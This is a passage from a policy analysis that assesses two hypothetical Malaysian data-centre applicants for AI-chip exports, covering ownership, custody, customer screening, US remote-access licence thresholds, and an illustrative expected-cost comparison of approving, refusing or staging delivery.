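An American parent matters because it gives officials legal reach. The assessor should use that reach to get better evidence on ownership and customers, and then grade the evidence. Giving A extra credit for being American would count the same advantage twice. Size can make a company easier to punish, or harder if the government depends on it.

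A famous name counts in a provider's favor if a scandal would drive customers away, but it is poor evidence that the provider knows who its customers are. Alvarez & Marsal describe how, in June 2026, the American government ordered the AI developer Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not reliably identify the nationality of everyone using them, so it disabled both models for all its customers that day. Those customers were using models, not renting chips, but hyperscalers also sell access to models.

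B can make up for some of what it lacks with a bank guarantee and an inspection right. The guarantee gives the exporter money to claim, and the inspection right gives it evidence of a kind that A's parent might be slow to provide. If B delivers these protections, they should count as much as they would at A.

### Criteria that others have proposed

The four roles that Heim and colleagues proposed for cloud providers overlap with the checks on security and customers. Their scheme doesn't include checks on ownership or custody, because they were designing oversight of AI development, mostly with American providers in mind. But they insisted that an AI company should not escape scrutiny by calling its use of chips internal, which for A means listing its parent's own AI teams among the users. They also criticised existing AI rules for lacking randomised spot checks, and an assessor needs such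 checks for most of the audited grades.

The grades draw most on Alvarez & Marsal, who want data centres to keep producing evidence of their own compliance, so that confidence in them is "continuous rather than episodic". They would apply the full system to very large or state-backed projects and lighter checks to routine sales in trusted markets. However, they leave open how to accredit the independent overseers, control their conflicts of interest and prevent a few firms from dominating the work. They cite G42's compliance system as evidence that the approach works and disclose that their practice helped design it at a previous employer, but the idea is sound without that example.

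In his memo for the Middle East Institute, Soliman argued that all trusted partners should meet the same published standards, from site security to preventing leaks of technology to restricted countries. The rubric follows him by using the same questions for A and B. He did not say how strong the evidence should be, but a common standard means little if one applicant proves its answers and the other only asserts them.

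The closest official precedent is the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2025 guidelines for validated end users, which would have let a young firm like B offer a credible plan in place of a record. The rubric is stricter because a plan is only a stated claim until someone carries it out, so B would have to produce records before getting even its first chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also asked for a plan or record of respecting human rights, which the four checks leave out. A provider could keep every chip in place, refuse every Chinese customer and still rent computing power to a police force that tracks dissidents. An assessor who cares about this would need a fifth check on what lawful customers do. RAND's security levels measure how strong an attacker the site could stop, so they fit within the security row, where an audited SL2 counts for more than a stated SL3.

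### Company A

A's ownership is easy to establish. Its parent is a listed American company whose audited accounts include the Malaysian subsidiary, and the Malaysian company register shows the same ownership.

Applicant A already has 9,000 chips in Malaysia. The assessor picks 60 serial numbers from the exporter's list and finds 59 of the machines in their racks and a repair record for the other. A also agrees to accept visits at short notice and to run Nvidia's location software on the new chips, which Nvidia does not require of hyperscalers. A therefore receives the highest grade for custody. It also supplies a full security audit of the building and the results of a recent break-in test.

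The customer files are complete, and A gives its supplier a running total of restricted use. The files show three customers with Chinese parent companies, all using chips in a hall that A plans to link to the new hall.

| Customer | B200s rented | TPP | Counts towards the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese games company | 120 | 4.3 million | Yes |
| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese carmaker | 250 | 9.0 million | Yes |
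| Chinese online retailer, for product recommendations only | 300 | 10.8 million | Probably not, if the exporter reports it |

A's order is exempt from the licence that Malaysia now requires, because A's ultimate parent is American. According to National Law Review, the supplier must in return report the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any other end users, and the model, TPP and quantity of the chips. For a January shipment, the report would be due on 1 February 2027.

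That exemption does not settle A's position, because other export controls still apply, including the one on remote access (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing*, 2026). The games company and the carmaker's subsidiary together rent 370 chips, or 13.3 million TPP, above the 12 million threshold. Neither would cross it alone, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds the rule unclear on whether to add separate customers together.

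If the supplier takes the cautious view and adds them, it needs a licence for the whole order. The control applies to chips going to a data centre that already provides this much access, regardless of who will use the new chips. Read literally, it could delay a delivery of 20,000 chips because of an excess of 37.

The total could rise further, to 24.1 million TPP, if the recommender exception is read narrowly. Holland & Knight apply it to the computing power used for recommendations, but WilmerHale describe it as applying when the data centre provides computing power only for a recommender system. A site that also serves the games company might not qualify under WilmerHale's wording. The law firms also differ on who counts as restricted. Jones Day include companies that people in China own or control, so A should consider adding a Singapore start-up whose controlling shareholder lives in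 Beijing.

A could cut the two customers back by 37 chips in total, which would bring them just below the threshold, or the supplier could apply for a licence. A could also keep the new hall separate from the old one and free of restricted customers, an approach Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider. The new chips would then need no licence for remote access. The old hall might still need one if A wanted to keep all 370 chips in use, and A would have to obtain it, not just apply for it, by 17 February 2027.

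A's exemption could also change. WilmerHale note that BIS can now notify individual companies that they need a licence to supply particular recipients, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer mention recent comments by President Trump about restricting data centres that American companies run abroad. Nobody knows yet whether a policy will follow, but a contract for 20,000 chips should specify who bears the cost if it does.

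The assessor can approve A in full once A has dealt with the Chinese customers in one of these ways. A's excellent custody record does not affect whether the supplier needs that licence.

### Company B

B's supplier needs a licence for every chip, because B has no American parent. BIS will consider how well Malaysia controls exports and works with American enforcers, as well as American security and foreign policy. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reported in late November that Malaysia's trade ministry did not yet have details of operators' Chinese customers. The government's lack of information could count against B even if B's own customer files are perfect.

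The ministry has started to act by having data-centre operators instructed not to host, lease space to or serve Megaspeed and the six related companies on the American blacklist, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). B should show that it has screened for all seven. BIS says it may respond with measures such as import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system if Malaysia tolerates evasion. Such a response could cut B off from new chips through no fault of its own.

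B does not need a licence for remote access as long as it has no restricted customers. Its supplier must still obtain information on B's customer checks. Suppliers must warn a buyer in writing about later changes of customers only when they ship without a licence, but B's supplier would be wise to warn B anyway.

The fund's 18 per cent stake in B needs closer examination. Two founders and a Malaysian pension fund hold the other 82 per cent, and bank records confirm that they paid for their shares. The shareholders' agreement gives the fund no right to appoint directors, veto decisions or see customer records, and the fund has lent B no money. The documents therefore show that the fund is not B's parent, and it does not appear to control B. If the assessor found a secret loan or a right to choose the chief executive, the fund would become an unexplained controller and the assessment would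 stop.

The fund's owners are still unknown, so the evidence is not strong enough for a large order. B can have an independent trustee vote the fund's shares for now, and the fund should name its owners or sell before B gets a second delivery. BIS may let the Affiliates Rule return in January. Even then, if the fund's owner turned out to be on the Entity List, the fund's 18 per cent stake would be too small to bring B automatically under the rule unless other listed companies also held shares. An exporter would still have good reason to insist on a sale.

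B's offer of full inspection is unproven, so the assessor should test it by asking on a Monday to visit on Wednesday, and then asking for the billing records once inside. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Jakarta Post that most operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients, and that landlords who supply only the building may know little about who uses the computing power. B rents its hall from such a landlord, so it needs the landlord's consent to inspections. It also needs permission from all twelve of its customers to show their files, which it can get in a few weeks, whereas A might need months to renegotiate thousands of contracts.

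The inspectors find that B's 1,200 older chips match their serial numbers and that the customer files are in order. B has a full security report on the building but has never hired a test team. B now has documented evidence or better on every check. That is enough for a first delivery of 2,000 chips, which would use about 3 megawatts. Another 6,000 could follow after a new count and a break-in test, once the issue of the fund's ownership is resolved. The last 12,000 would wait until B's location software and its running total for restricted customers had worked for several months.

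B's lender could help enforce these terms. Katten recommends that lenders check export compliance before lending and treat a breach as a default. This would give the lender its own reason to watch B, but the loan should also bar the lender from selling the chips without the supplier's consent.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Audited | Control documented; the fund's owners unknown |
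| Custody | Continuously verified | Audited for 1,200 older chips |
| Customers | Continuously verified, with three Chinese-owned customers | Audited, with no restricted customers |
| Security | Audited | Documented |
| Licence for chips going to Malaysia | No, if the supplier reports monthly | Yes |
| Licence for remote access | Yes on the cautious reading, unless A reduces or separates the use | No, while its customers stay the same |
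| Decision | All 20,000 once the customer problem is solved | 2,000 first, subject to a licence |

### The cost of each mistake

An assessor could approve B's whole order and find that B sends chips to China, or refuse B and turn away an honest company. The following figures are invented to show how the two mistakes compare:

- B has a 10 per cent chance of being dishonest.
- A dishonest B would divert half the chips it holds before anyone stopped it.
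- Each diverted chip would do $200,000 of harm to American interests.
- Refusing an honest B would cost $200 million in lost sales, weaker competition and friction with Malaysia.
- Starting an honest B with 2,000 chips would cost $30 million in delay.
- If B is dishonest, there is an 80 per cent chance that inspectors will discover it during the first delivery. Otherwise B gets the full order and diverts half of it.

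Approving the whole order carries a 10 per cent chance of losing 10,000 chips, equivalent to about 23,000 H100s. That would do $2 billion of harm, so the expected loss is $200 million. Refusing B has a 90 per cent chance of costing $200 million, so the expected loss is $180 million.

Refusal is slightly better on these figures, but approval is better if the chance that B is dishonest is below about 9 per cent. No assessor can reliably tell 8 per cent from 10, so a simple choice between approval and refusal would depend on a guess.

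The smaller first delivery does much better. If B is dishonest, the expected harm is 0.8 × $200 million + 0.2 × $2 billion, or $560 million. A 10 per cent chance of that harm comes to $56 million. The likely cost of delay adds $27 million, for a total of $83 million.

The table changes one assumption at a time and gives expected losses in millions of dollars. In the row where refusal costs less, the cost of delay falls in proportion.

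| Assumption changed | Approve all 20,000 | Refuse | 2,000 first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 180 | 83 | 2,000 first |
| Harm per chip is $100,000 | 100 | 180 | 55 | 2,000 first |
| Chance that B is dishonest is 30% | 600 | 140 | 189 | Refuse |
| Refusing an honest B costs $50 million | 200 | 45 | 63 | Refuse |
| Inspectors have a 20% chance of discovering a dishonest B early | 200 | 180 | 191 | Refuse |

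The harm from refusing an honest B is hard to estimate, partly because another buyer might take the chips. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026), analysts at Kenanga Investment Bank expect demand to favour American customers and operators without Chinese links. Malaysian builders would therefore lose little if a hyperscaler replaced B, but the market would have one fewer competitor.

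Economy-wide estimates are less useful for judging a single refusal. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that CIMB Bank expects the curbs to cut Malaysia's 2027 growth by 0.19 percentage points in the worst case. That case assumes that data centres are disrupted for six months and a quarter of the capacity under construction is postponed, which is far more than the loss of B's order. American officials may also give Malaysian losses less weight than harm to their own country.

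The assessor can do more about the other two assumptions that make refusal the best choice. Tracing the fund's owners could move the estimated chance that B is dishonest well above or below 10 per cent. If the chance of early discovery were 80 per cent, the smaller delivery would be better than refusal until the chance that B is dishonest reached about 23 per cent.

On the original figures, a smaller first delivery is better than refusal only if inspectors have at least a 26 per cent chance of catching a dishonest B before the second delivery. That chance depends on how the inspections work. A patient cheat would leave the first 2,000 chips untouched and wait for the other 18,000. Inspectors therefore need to keep making unannounced counts after the later deliveries, when B has more chips to sell and less reason to comply.
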